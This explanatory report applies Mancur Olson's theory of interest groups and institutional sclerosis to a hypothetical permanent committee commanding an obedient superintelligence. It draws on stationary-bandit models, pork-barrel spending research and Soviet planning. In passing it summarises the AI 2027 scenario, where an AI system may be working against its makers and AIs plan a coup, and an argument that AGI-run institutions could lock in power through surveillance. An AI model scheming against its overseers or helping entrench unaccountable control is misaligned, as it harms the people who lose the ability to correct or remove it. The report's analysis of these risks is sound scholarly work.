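# Interest Groups and Institutional Sclerosis in a Permanent Body That Commands Superintelligence

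## Olson's theory and the kind of body it is applied to

Mancur Olson was an American economist who studied how people with a shared interest come to act together and how their success harms everyone else. His best-known argument is that countries that stay stable for a long time accumulate cartels, trade unions, professional associations and lobbies, which win income for their own members and obstruct change until growth slows. Military defeat or revolution destroys many of these groups, and growth tends to recover afterwards.

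In Olson's theory, stable societies grow more rigid until something breaks up their interest groups. He had little reason to ask what would happen to a ruling body that nothing could break up. No such body exists, but some writers on artificial intelligence think one could. It would be a group of people, with members replaced over time, whose collective decisions an obedient superintelligence carries out, and nobody outside the group would be strong enough to threaten it. A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. This report calls such a group the commanding body. Hardly anyone has applied Olson's theory to it directly, so the application here is an inference, and it is only as good as the match between Olson's groups and the people in the commanding body.

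### Why some groups act and most do not

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) attacked the assumption, then common among economists and political scientists, that a group will work for a result if everyone in it would gain. A later summary of the theory, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), uses farmers as the example. Suppose a tariff would raise the price of a crop. Every grower gets the higher price, whether or not they paid dues to the lobby, and one farmer's dues will almost never decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money and hopes that the others pay. Enjoying a benefit that a group has won without helping to pay for it is called free riding. Since every farmer can reason the same way, the lobby may never form, even if all of them want the tariff.

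Whether a group secures a benefit depends largely on how many people share the interest. Let V be the total gain to the group, C the cost of securing the benefit, and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member comes out ahead by paying the whole cost alone whenever F × V is greater than C, or in Olson's form, F > C/V. As an invented example, suppose a privilege is worth 100 to a group and costs 10 to obtain. If five members share it equally, each gets 20, and any one of them would rather pay the whole 10 than go without. If fifty share it equally, each gets only 2, so no member would pay the 10 alone.

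Even the group of five will usually end up with too little of the benefit. The member who pays stops buying when the next unit costs as much as that member's own share of what it adds. Someone with a fifth of the gain therefore stops when the next unit costs a fifth of what it is worth to the group, although the group would do best to continue until cost and worth were equal. Members with smaller stakes have by then received the benefit free and add nothing, so the biggest beneficiary carries a disproportionate part of the burden. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

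Olson accordingly sorted groups into three kinds. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the shared benefit to justify providing it alone, so the benefit will probably arrive without any organisation. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for people to notice who is shirking, and it may or may not strike a bargain. A latent group is so large that one person's contribution makes no visible difference, and left to itself it does nothing. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly belong to latent groups. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. If there are only two players and they can agree to act together, there is almost no room for a free rider.

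Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards given only to those who contribute or penalties imposed only on those who do not. For example, a union may be able to make membership a condition of employment. A farm organisation may take its dues out of the rebates farmers get from its cooperatives, and a medical association may offer its members referrals, insurance and the professional journal. Devising such incentives takes ingenuity and usually a lot of time, and it is easier for people with an established position than for people without one, such as the unemployed, who have no workplace to picket. Olson concluded that collective action has, on the whole, a "strong anti-egalitarian and pro-establishment impact".

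He also applied the argument to meetings, which are closer to the present subject than farmers are. A meeting's decision affects everyone present, whether or not they studied the question, so each person can free ride on the others' preparation. The larger the meeting, the less reason each person has to prepare. Olson thought this helped to explain why organisations give real work to small committees, and he cited John James's 1951 research. James found that subgroups in a large bank averaged 6.5 members if they took action and 14 if they did not, while United States Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4. The bank's secretary told James that it deliberately kept committees small when it expected action, so the figures may reflect organisers' beliefs about size more than the effects of size. A. Paul Hare's controlled experiments, in which groups of five boys generally performed better than groups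 of twelve, come closer to testing those effects.

The sociologist Oliver (2014) cites empirical findings that contrast with Olson's pessimism about large groups, and finds them unsurprising because a larger group has more resources and more potential contributors. If that is right, the public outside a commanding body may be easier to organise than Olson would expect. This matters less inside the body, where numbers are small and Olson himself expects some collective action.

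### From lobbies to the decline of nations

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson used the same reasoning to explain why some economies grow and others stall. According to Heckelman's *Explaining the rain*, a survey of research on the 1982 book, the link to Olson's earlier book is that economic growth is itself a public good. A group that campaigns for faster growth pays the full cost of its campaign but receives only a small part of the benefit, which spreads across the whole society. A group that campaigns for a larger share of existing income keeps most of what it wins, while the costs fall mainly on others. Share-seeking groups, which Olson calls distributional coalitions, therefore form more readily than growth-seeking ones. The exception is a group with an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in the whole society large enough that the group bears much of the damage it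 causes.

Even a small group needs time to find leaders and strike its bargain, so coalitions accumulate the longer a society stays stable, and a society that has recently been through a catastrophe has few of them. Econlib gives the example of steel producers who lobby for restrictions on imported steel. Every user of steel then pays more, and people in other industries see the success and organise for restrictions of their own. Each measure does only slight harm, but as coalitions and their measures accumulate, decisions, adaptation and growth all slow. This condition is usually called institutional sclerosis.

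Olson thought this explained the "economic miracles" of Germany, Japan and Italy after the Second World War, which had destroyed their organised groups. Britain, which had led the world in growth for nearly a century, suffered no such catastrophe, and its later slow growth became known as the "British disease". On this account, upheaval does not always help growth, because constant instability opens new ways to seek rents (income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use, usually secured by privilege). Heckelman takes Olson to predict the best growth where an upheaval is recent and people expect long stability to follow. Heckelman also judges that tests have generally, though not uniformly, supported the theory.

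Olson drew nine implications from all this, which Thingfinder (2014), a blog, reproduces in full. Six of them bear on a commanding body. In plain words, and with Olson's numbering:

- Implication 2: a stable society with unchanged boundaries gathers more collusions and more organised groups as time passes.
- Implication 4: on balance these groups lower efficiency and total income, and they make political life more divisive.
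- Implication 6: a coalition decides more slowly than the individuals or firms that make it up, because it has to bargain its way to each decision, and its agenda becomes crowded. It also fixes prices more often than quantities. Members can check one another's prices more easily, as the economics blog Marginal Revolution explains in *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021).
- Implication 7: coalitions slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources to better uses, and so reduce the rate of growth as well as the level of income.
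- Implication 8: once a coalition is big enough to succeed, it becomes exclusive, and it tries to limit the range of incomes and values among its members.
- Implication 9: as coalitions accumulate, regulation and the understandings between groups become more complex, government takes on a larger role, and social evolution turns towards dividing wealth and away from producing it.

Implication 8 has roots in the 1965 book. Firms that keep a price high want fewer firms in the market, because a newcomer takes sales from them, while a lobby for lower taxes usually welcomes new members, because one more beneficiary takes nothing from the rest. Olson did not discuss a commanding body, but his distinction suggests that its members would guard its seats closely, because each additional vote dilutes the existing ones.

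This can happen without bad people. Marginal Revolution quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on American cities that struggle to build even small street-side parks because the fire service has safety concerns, the transport agency loses revenue, and some designs obstruct disabled people. "Most decisions along the way make individual sense," Klein writes, but everyone rather dislikes the outcome.

Olson's theory does not fit this body neatly. He wrote mainly about what he called "extra-governmental" groups, which stand outside the state and press it for favours. A commanding body is the state, or something above it, and the coalitions that matter most would form among its own members and the people around them. The 1965 logic still applies fairly well, since it concerns any set of people with a common interest, and Olson himself used it on committees, partnerships and shareholders. His claim about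 accumulation is harder to apply. He based it on unions, cartels and lobbies in market economies, and his cases don't show whether factions inside a ruling council accumulate in the same way.

### Four assumptions

The description of the commanding body rests on four assumptions. The first is that the superintelligence obeys the body's decision rule and has no competing aims. If the rule is majority vote, it carries out what the majority decides; if the rule is unanimity, it acts only when every member agrees. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this obedience, and the assumption sets that problem aside to isolate the problem of how the human members behave.

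The body also has several members and replaces them by election, appointment, inheritance or some other means. A single permanent dictator is therefore a different case. Because the body replaces its members, it outlasts them, and a bargain between two members can pass to their successors.

No foreign power, rebel movement or second machine can defeat, overthrow or outcompete the body, so it is spared the shocks that, in Olson's theory, clear out coalitions. It also lasts for centuries, which gives Olson's implication 2, that stable societies accumulate coalitions over time, longer to operate than it has had in any modern state.

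*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), gives a concrete example. In it, AI systems at an invented American company, OpenBrain, overtake human researchers. After a whistleblower reveals that one system may be working against its makers, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. In the gentler of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It later grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, among them the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Members can also read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, a rule meant to stop anyone from using the AI to plot against colleagues.

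The committee's members already disagree about politics. As a presidential election approaches, they back different candidates and argue over what help the AI may give, then settle on equal access for both major parties. By 2030 China's government has fallen in a coup planned by AI systems, and countries are joining a world government evidently controlled by the United States. The scenario leaves open whether the committee hands its power back to democratic institutions. According to the scenario, if the committee refuses, it could probably lock in its position indefinitely. The story ends well before the replacement of members would begin to matter, so it illustrates only the start of a commanding body.

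*AI 2027* forecasts an outcome that its authors do not recommend. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a 2026 sequel in which the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade spent partly on spreading the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan has "multiple companies across multiple countries" scaling up slowly, so there would be rivals.

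### Why such a body might last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that an institution built on AGI could survive much longer than the centuries assumed here. The argument has three steps.

An institution first needs a way to preserve its purpose. Laws and founding texts leave gaps, but an AI system could store a detailed understanding of the founders' intentions and judge situations they never imagined. Error-correcting codes keep digital copies accurate, and if copies are kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could erase them all.

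The institution then has to keep its agents faithful. Because human officials have desires of their own, AI systems could take over every task on which the institution's survival depends. The institution could test these systems in simulations, reset them often to a well-tested state, and take a majority vote among many of them to cancel out random drift in their values. This part of the argument depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match the intended ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that enough time and effort would solve it, but they consider this the less certain part of their case.

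Last, the institution has to survive attack. They call an institution dominant if it has uncontested economic and military dominance, at least for a while. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, and carry out enough surveillance to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power or leaving to settle space. The remaining limits would be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. This is a claim about feasibility, and they say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

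They are especially sure that stability could last millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. This reason bears directly on Olson's theory. A state with rivals suffers for its sclerosis when a faster-growing neighbour overtakes it. A dominant institution has no such neighbour, so it could presumably be both sclerotic and secure unless gridlock stopped it from maintaining its defences. Standing orders to the machine might keep those defences running.

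*AGI and Lock-in* also allows for an institution that is stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, which describes a commanding body almost exactly. The paper suggests that it might be good to leave this kind of opening for democratic voting or moral reflection. It does not examine how the people who hold the votes would behave towards one another over hundreds of years, and its safeguards do not cover that behaviour. Loyal machines can put down a revolt, but they cannot stop three members from agreeing to vote together, because the machines take their orders from the vote.

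## Why members of a body that owns everything might still work against the whole

Olson's coalitions do harm because each bears so little of the damage. A commanding body that owns everything, or controls everything so fully that legal ownership makes no difference, bears every loss itself. Nobody could have a more encompassing interest, so Olson's theory seems to predict that the body would look after the world fairly well and would need no rivals to keep it efficient. Olson made most of this argument himself in work after *The Rise and Decline of Nations*.

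### The bandit who stays

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts from a country without a government. Roving bandits take whatever they find because anything they leave goes to the next gang, and people stop producing what they cannot keep. A "stationary bandit", who seizes the territory and settles there, monopolises theft, turns it into regular taxes, and grows richer when the subjects produce more. The bandit therefore gains by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile and by spending some of the takings on order and other public goods that raise production.

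*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) turned the story into a mathematical model and extended it from dictators to ruling majorities. *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire, 2015) restates the model's main parts. Let F be the fraction of market income that members of the ruling group earn, and let t be the tax rate they set for everyone. The group keeps its own earnings and receives the taxes the others pay, so its share of total income is S = F + (1 − F)t.

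In a simplified version of the model without public goods, output is 1 without redistribution and falls to 1 − t when people face a tax of t. The ruling group then wants to maximise (F + (1 − F)t)(1 − t). A higher tax raises the first factor, which is the group's share of output, but lowers the second, which is output itself. The best tax rate for the group is t = (1 − 2F)/(2(1 − F)).

| Ruling group's share of market income (F) | Tax rate it chooses | Output | Ruling group's income | Everyone else's income |
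|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A dictator who earns nothing in the market takes half of all output and halves the economy by doing so. A group that earns a quarter of market income takes a third. Once the group earns half, it stops redistributing, because the first unit of tax would cost it as much in lost earnings as it gained from the others. McGuire and Olson call a group above this threshold "super-encompassing" and prove that it also provides the ideal level of public goods. The threshold is exactly one half only because of the line chosen here to relate output to the tax rate, but in general some threshold exists below full ownership.

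A body that owns everything is past any such threshold. It has nobody left to tax, and it bears the full loss from any waste.

The reassurance is weaker for people outside the body. In the model, rulers hold back because heavily taxed people work less. An obedient superintelligence that runs the factories would produce just as much no matter who received the output. If output falls by only a quarter of a point for each point of tax, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A group that earns half of market income, which took nothing in the table, would then take everything. McGuire also considers a selfish ruler who can collect a fixed sum without discouraging work. That ruler invests efficiently but pushes the subjects down to the lowest level of welfare at which they will still leave the ruler in power. A fairly direct inference from the model is that this floor disappears if nobody can remove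 the rulers. An encompassing interest would then protect the body's property, but it would protect outsiders only if the body needed their work or its members happened to care about them.

In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximiser. *On Democracy, Regime Duration, and Economic Growth* (Grier and Munger, 2006) quotes Cowen's suggestion that Stalin and Mao "may have been maximizing personal power or perhaps something even more ...". Cowen adds that a stationary bandit may keep a population poor for fear that richer and freer people would revolt. A commanding body would have little reason to fear revolt, but the point about power is harder to dismiss. If members want to rank above their colleagues, no amount of growth can satisfy all of them, and a member may accept a poorer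 world for a higher place in it.

### What happens when the owner is a committee

Both versions of the model treat the ruling group as a single person. McGuire acknowledges that the analysis leaves out conflicts and compromises inside the government. This omission matters little for a king, but a commanding body is a committee, and no single member holds all of its encompassing interest. In a body of twelve equal members, each holds a twelfth.

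A bloc with a share s of the total can gain by taking wealth from its colleagues, even if this shrinks the total. If it takes one unit and the total shrinks by L, the bloc gains 1 and bears s × L of the loss, which is the whole loss only if the bloc includes everyone. The move therefore pays as long as L is less than 1/s, which Olson called the reciprocal rule. A group with 1% of the total will keep taking until the damage is 100 times what it takes. A bloc of three members out of twelve stops at 4 times, and a bloc of seven stops at about 1.7 times.

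In Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, Olson compares narrow interest groups to "wrestlers battling over the contents of a china shop", who break more than they carry off. His standard contrasting example was Sweden, which escaped wartime destruction and kept its lobbies but still grew well. According to Econlib, Olson attributed this to organisations so inclusive that they had to take into account the damage they caused. McLean (1998), in *Good government*, is less sure that the example lasted. The bargains between capital and labour in Sweden and Germany looked successful when Olson's 1982 book came out, but the economies that did well over the next two decades were the English-speaking ones, which had no such bargains.

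A faction of seven in the commanding body would be much more careful with the world's wealth than a steel lobby, but it would still destroy one and a half units of that wealth to move one unit from the other five members to itself.

The losses would probably come from what the members order the superintelligence to do. Discouraged workers are an unlikely source, for the reason already given. If the superintelligence does whatever the members vote for, it will also carry out projects that use more of the body's resources than they are worth, and political scientists have a theory about why committees approve such projects.

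### Private projects at common expense

In 1981 Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen formally modeled wasteful local spending by legislatures. *The Law of k/n* (Chen and Malhotra 2007) describes the 1981 model, in which each legislator decides the size of a project in the home district and the whole population pays for it. With n districts, each district pays 1/n of the cost. According to this "law of 1/n", projects become larger and more wasteful as the number of districts grows, because each legislator's district pays a smaller share of the cost of its own project.

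A hypothetical example shows how much waste shared costs can cause. Suppose a project of size x is worth 12x − x²/2 to the member who receives it and costs the common budget 6x. Another unit of size is worth 12 − x and costs 6, so the efficient size is 6. At that size the benefit is 54 and the cost is 36, for a surplus of 18. But a member who pays a twelfth of the cost pays only 0.5 per unit, and so expands the project until x = 11.5. The benefit is then 71.875 and the cost is 69, so the surplus falls to 2.875.

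If all twelve members do this, each ends up with 2.875 instead of the 18 each could have had. No member gains by holding back alone. One who cut the home project to 6 would lose about 15 and save the other eleven about 30 in total. All twelve may understand this and still order the larger project.

Most of the loss comes with the first few members. A sole owner gets the full 18 from a project. With two members each project yields 13.5, with five about 6.5, and with fifty about 0.7. Adding members also adds projects, each of which could yield 18, but the total surplus never passes 36 however many people join, because sharing costs more widely cancels nearly all the surplus the new projects could add.

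In the 1981 model, a second distortion arises because legislators count project money spent inside their district as a gain, since it goes to local businesses. *Supplementary Materials for "The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending"* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2021) sets out the model's algebra, which divides a project's cost into money spent inside the district, money spent elsewhere, and side effects such as higher prices for local firms. A similar distortion might arise in a commanding body if members valued control over the machinery that carried out their projects, but that is speculation.

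So far each member has been free to act alone. Voting would let the body refuse projects, but under majority rule a member who wants one needs six allies, and the obvious way to get them is to support their projects. Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, explains why such deals tend to grow beyond a bare majority. Suppose each project brings its sponsor b and costs c, with c less than b, and everyone shares the costs. If only seven of twelve projects pass and nobody knows in advance whose, a member can expect seven twelfths of b − c. If all twelve pass, every member gets b − c for certain. Legislators therefore do better under a norm of passing everyone's projects. This norm is harmless when projects are worth their cost, but when each sponsor also chooses the size of its project, it produces the result in the example above.

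Suppose instead that seven of the twelve members in the example agree to fund only their own projects and choose the sizes together, while all twelve pay. The seven bear 7/12 of the cost, so they face a price of 3.5 per unit and settle on a size of 8.5. Each of them gains about 36, and each of the excluded five loses about 30. The total surplus for the body is about 104, compared with 34.5 when all twelve choose their own sizes and 216 when every member's project has the efficient size. In this example, the majority therefore wastes less than an arrangement in which no member's request is refused. At a size of 8.5, a further unit costs 6 and is worth 3.5 to its sponsor. That ratio of 12/7, or about 1.7, is the limit the reciprocal rule sets for seven members out of twelve.

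### Whether larger bodies really spend more

Economists and political scientists have tested the law mostly by comparing the size of legislatures with the size of budgets, and the early results tended to support it. Chen and Malhotra report that American city councils that were 1% larger spent 0.11% to 0.32% more per resident. In Georgia's counties, one additional commissioner was associated with a 4.2% to 8.5% rise in spending. Bradbury and Crain (2001), in *Legislative organization and government spending*, found the same pattern across democratic countries, though it was weaker where a legislature had two chambers.

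American state legislatures, nearly all of which have two chambers, fit the pattern less well. From 1960 to 1990, each additional state senate seat was associated with about ten dollars more spending per person. Additional lower-house seats made no clear difference, and in a later study they were associated with lower spending. Chen and Malhotra proposed that this is because several lower-house districts usually lie within one senate district, so a lower-house member has to share a project with neighbours and has less reason to fight for it. Their model also requires a majority in both chambers, instead of assuming that each legislator can spend freely. Senate size still raises spending, so majority voting alone does not remove the problem.

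Later work has found much less support for the law. Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending*, pooled thirty studies and found no reliable effect in either direction. For lower-chamber size and spending per person, the combined estimate from sixteen studies was 0.022 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.256 to 0.299. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

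A commanding body would presumably have a single chamber, and two of their findings about single-chamber legislatures point in opposite directions. Studies of such legislatures tended to give the law more support. But all four studies that used a regression-discontinuity design looked at single-chamber bodies (one in Finland and Sweden, the others in Germany, Italy and Indonesia), and all four found that more legislators meant *less* spending. This design compares places just above and just below a cut-off, such as a population figure at which a council gains seats, so the places should be alike in most other respects. Its results deserve more weight than simple correlations, since towns with large councils may have other reasons to spend, but four studies are not many.

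The law might also fail or even reverse in theory. David Primo and James Snyder showed in 2008 that it depends on who pays and who benefits. In Chen and Malhotra's summary of their argument, the law holds for projects whose benefits stay with one group, but it may fail if benefits spill over to others or if districts pay part of the cost themselves. Suppose that each member in the example above pays half the cost of the home project directly and the common budget covers the rest. The member's share of the cost rises from a twelfth to just over a half, the chosen size falls from 11.5 to 8.75, and the surplus rises from about 3 to about 14.

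A larger legislature can also spend less. When the same population is split into more districts, each project serves fewer people. If sharing a good takes little away from each user, serving fewer people lowers its total value, so each district wants less of it. This effect can outweigh the temptation to overspend if districts also pay much of the cost of their own projects.

Spending is a poor measure of waste. *Legislature size and welfare* used changes in the size of Brazilian city councils between 2005 and 2008 and found that an additional councillor raised primary-school enrolment and lowered infant mortality. The quality of education and preventive health care did not change. The councillors apparently favoured services that voters notice and politicians can easily take credit for, so their choices were somewhat inefficient but not pure waste.

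The tests therefore give little support to the idea that a commanding body of thirty would be much worse than one of fifteen. They are less informative about the difference between one owner and a handful of owners, which matters more here. In the invented example, going from thirty members to sixty raises the size of each project only from 11.8 to 11.9, which no statistical study could detect. Going from one member to five raises it from 6 to 10.8, but no legislature has a single member, so nobody has observed this larger increase. The setting also differs, because legislators answer to voters and share a budget that other people have earned, while members of a commanding body would share what they own.

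### What keeps the interest whole

These models suggest that the number of members in a commanding body matters less than whether they choose the whole programme together. Twelve people who each control part of the superintelligence's effort would waste most of what they could have. If they agreed to keep every project to its efficient size, each could gain about 15, and twelve people are few enough to negotiate that agreement directly.

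Some economists think that political bargaining normally continues until nobody can find another deal that benefits everyone. Olson (1996) describes this view in *Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk* and answers that incomes differ between countries by a factor of more than twenty, which neither resources nor access to technology can explain, so bad institutions must leave enormous gains unclaimed. His reply is good for countries of millions but less convincing for twelve people with a superintelligent adviser.

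The decision rule is a bigger obstacle to the efficient agreement than the difficulty of finding it. Each member receives 18 under that agreement. If the machine obeys a majority, any seven members could break the agreement, fund only their own projects and receive about 36 each. The machine would carry out the new order as faithfully as the old one. A unanimity rule would prevent this, because the five losers would refuse. But any one member could then block the agreement until the others paid them to consent, so unanimity protects the common interest only if members do not exploit their vetoes.

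Equal stakes help, though by less than one might expect. Suppose one member holds 60% of the total and pays 60% of every bill, while the other eleven split the rest. The large member behaves almost like an owner and chooses a project of 8.4. The small ones now pay less than 4% each and are even more careless than before, so the total surplus falls from 34.5 to about 29. But if the large member can also veto other people's projects, that member has much of the stationary bandit's restraint. The body is then close to a dictatorship, and the small members have to rely on that person's goodwill.

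The body and its members may differ most in tenure. Olson argued that a ruler who expects to leave soon will confiscate any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield before then. If an asset worth 100 yields 4 a year in tax, a ruler with forty years ahead collects 160 by leaving it alone, while one with ten years ahead would collect only 40 and does better by seizing it. Grier and Munger studied 134 countries from 1950 to 2003 and found that growth in autocracies rose with the age of the regime for about 35 years and then declined. The rise fits Olson's argument, since young dictatorships are often insecure. The decline needs another explanation, which may partly be that ageing rulers lack a settled successor.

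Olson thought no autocracy could escape this problem for good. A council strong enough to guarantee an orderly succession would also be strong enough to overrule the autocrat, so the country would no longer be an autocracy. A commanding body is such a council, and it could order the superintelligence to enforce its rules of succession. It could then plan for centuries as an institution.

The body may own everything, but each member may hold only a share of it for a limited time. Suppose a member with a twelfth of the total and a ten-year term votes for something that causes steady damage over a hundred years. Only a tenth of the damage falls within the term, and the member bears a twelfth of that, or 1/120 of the whole. Members who expected to live very long, or to pass their seats to their children, would take a longer view. For a narrow bloc even that helps only a little, because a member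 with a twelfth of the total who lived through the entire century would still ignore eleven twelfths of the loss.

Shorter tenure does not always make people greedier. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives* looked at seven American state legislatures and found that members brought less state money to their districts once term limits barred them from running again. They no longer needed the money to win votes. Whether long tenure splits a commanding body may therefore depend on what a member must do to keep the seat. A member who holds it for life and owes it to nobody has little reason to serve a faction, but one who needs a patron's support every few years has to pay for it, and the common budget is the easiest place to find the money. Soviet managers colluded with one another even though the state had full ownership and they held no votes.

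## Which groups could still organise, and what they could extract

Soviet managers could extract rents because the planners needed them. To extract a rent, a group has to be able to withhold something other people want and stop its own members from supplying it anyway. Members of small groups can enforce this by watching one another, but larger groups need selective incentives.

How much a group can extract depends on how well others could do without it. Suppose a factory earns 100 with its present workers and would earn 70 with the best available replacements. The workers can extract up to 30 by threatening to leave. If they ask for more, the owner is better off replacing them. The same kind of limit applies to people who withhold information, votes or consent. An obedient superintelligence would reduce some of these limits to zero and leave others unchanged.

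### How Soviet managers got round the owner

Stalin's state owned all of industry, so he had about as encompassing an interest in an economy as any ruler has had. Woodruff's (2001) mostly hostile review of Olson's last book, *Power and Prosperity*, praises its account of how Stalin used this position. The state paid workers by the piece and charged high prices for necessities. Workers therefore gave up most of the value of their output just to live, but kept much more of whatever they produced beyond that. This was much like collecting a fixed sum from each worker, as McGuire's selfish ruler does.

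In a 1991 paper, *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, Olson and a fellow economist, Peter Murrell, had already examined how well such economies grew. Because poor countries can grow fast by copying richer ones, they estimated each country's opportunity for catch-up growth and judged its performance against that. By this standard, the centrally planned economies did relatively well in the early postwar years, then steadily worse compared with the market economies. Murrell and Olson attribute the good years to the dictator's encompassing interest in a productive country, and the decline to collusion among subordinates, who gradually overcame the difficulties of collective action and restricted the information that reached the centre.

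The subordinates had plenty of chances to do so. *Soviet Economic Law* (Stephan, 1990) describes how an enterprise manager bargained with a branch administration for more inputs and a lower production target. The administration bargained with a ministry, which bargained with Gosplan, the state planning committee. Managers told the ministry only what they had to, ministries told Gosplan as little as possible, and no ministry shared information with another. A manager who produced at full capacity and admitted it could expect a higher target.

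Each manager therefore benefited from hiding capacity, even without organising with others. Managers colluded to silence the people who could expose them. According to Woodruff's summary of Olson, suppliers and customers had helped planners by complaining about one another, which exposed hidden capacity and shoddy goods. Parallel state firms had also helped by promising more output as they competed for resources. Over time the firms learned to cover for each other, and planners lost both kinds of help.

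Murrell and Olson conclude that the resulting sclerosis was even worse than in market economies. This is likely because Soviet ministries had no domestic rivals, whereas a private firm that hides what it can do loses customers to its competitors. Olson later blamed the same process for the end of communism. Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is Now Online* reports his view that managers, bureaucrats and workers came to share control of the state enterprises that had supplied most of the tax revenue. By the late 1980s, these enterprises passed on almost nothing to the government, which was broke.

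### Whether collusion caused the decline

Woodruff's main objection is that collusion did not grow. Ministries could already block the planners' priorities under Stalin, and unofficial exchange between enterprises was as common in the 1930s as in the 1980s. Under Brezhnev, pressure from the Politburo, the party's top committee, could still move resources, though only to a limited extent. Collusion that stayed about the same for fifty years cannot easily explain why economic growth slowed. It could still have done harm, however. Woodruff's evidence suggests that the groups formed within a decade or so and then stayed, which would be a problem for a commanding body that expected a long period without them.

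The early success is also in doubt. Bergh, Bjørnskov and Kouba (2025), in *The growth consequences of socialism*, studied 22 developing countries, most of which adopted state ownership and central planning in the 1960s and 1970s. They estimate that these countries lost about two percentage points of annual growth in the first decade, compared with similar countries, and describe the losses in Central and Eastern Europe after the Second World War as qualitatively similar. If that is right, an encompassing ruler does not guarantee a good start. But many of these rulers had only recently come to power and may have felt much less secure than Stalin did.

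Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, offers a different explanation, based on the cost of making people comply. In this model a dictator can pay m to monitor output. Monitoring prevents theft worth s, and it lets the dictator promise a reward r for high output and threaten a punishment p for low output. Hard work costs the producer e and adds f to output. The producer works hard only if r + p exceeds e, and the dictator gains only if f + s exceeds m + r. A workable reward therefore lies between e − p and f + s − m.

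Suppose, with invented numbers, that effort costs the producer 10 and adds 12 to output, theft is worth 3, monitoring costs 5 and the punishment is worth 4. Any reward between 6 and 10 then suits both sides. If the punishment weakens to 2 and monitoring rises to 8, the producer wants more than 8 and the dictator will pay less than 7. No reward then suits both, and the economy can drop suddenly from high effort to low. The producer also has to believe the dictator's promises, since in any single round the dictator gains more by breaking them. A dictator who expects many more rounds has a reason to keep them.

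Harrison argues that all of these costs rose for Soviet leaders. As workers became more skilled, the state lost more output by imprisoning or demoting them. People learned more about Western incomes and expected larger rewards. New products and services made output harder to measure. Non-military services grew from a sixth of employment before the war to a third in the 1980s, and their real output was essentially unmeasured. The share of adults who belonged to the Communist Party, whose members checked on managers in every workplace, rose from under 1% in the early 1920s to 9% in the late 1980s. Harrison takes this as a rough sign that monitoring was becoming more expensive, although the share of public employees officially engaged in administration stayed at about 2%.

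Harrison also points out that Soviet growth slowed but did not stop. Output per head rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987, and the trend stayed positive even after it weakened in the mid-1970s. Then real incomes fell by a third in four years. Harrison thinks the strikes of 1989 set off this collapse. Models of rent-seeking usually explain slow growth, not collapse, so the collapse counts against Olson's later claim about the end of communism. It is a much weaker objection to the 1991 paper, which set out to explain a gradual decline.

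Two other explanations also don't require collusion. Stephan describes John Moore's argument that Moscow preferred rigidity. Long production runs, fixed prices and hostility to new products made managers easier to supervise, because they had fewer ways to deceive anyone when their factories made the same thing every year. Bergh and colleagues cite a 1995 study by William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, who found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was among the lowest in the world after accounting for investment in equipment and education. Easterly and Fischer thought this was because Soviet industry could not easily substitute machines for workers, so each addition to its capital raised output by less than the one before.

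None of these critics denies that Soviet producers misled the planners. Although the evidence that growing collusion caused the decline is fairly weak, there is strong evidence that managers hid what they could do. This concealment is enough to show that an owner of everything can lose control of much of it to people with no formal power, if the owner depends on them.

### What the machine takes away

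Machines that do all the work would end most of this dependence. In Harrison's model, effort would be no burden, so nobody would need a reward for it. A strike like those of 1989 would be a protest with no effect on output. Machines could replace workers everywhere, which would remove the difficulty that Easterly and Fischer describe. Moore's reason for rigidity would also disappear, because rulers who could check a new factory as easily as an old one would have no need to suppress new products.

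The body might still employ human officials because it liked having people in those posts. It would not need their work, so a threat to resign would carry little weight. Labour would keep some value wherever people specifically wanted a human to do the work. For example, if several members of the body were devout and would accept rites only from human priests, the priests could gain some bargaining power by refusing to perform them, though much less than they would have if they controlled the coal supply.

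Hidden information about production would largely disappear for a similar reason. Soviet planners relied on reports from the people they were trying to check, and Stephan notes that the quality of information fell with every layer of officials it passed through. A superintelligence that ran the factories would take its own measurements, with no officials in between. If it gave every member the same reports, no member could gain by understating what a factory can produce.

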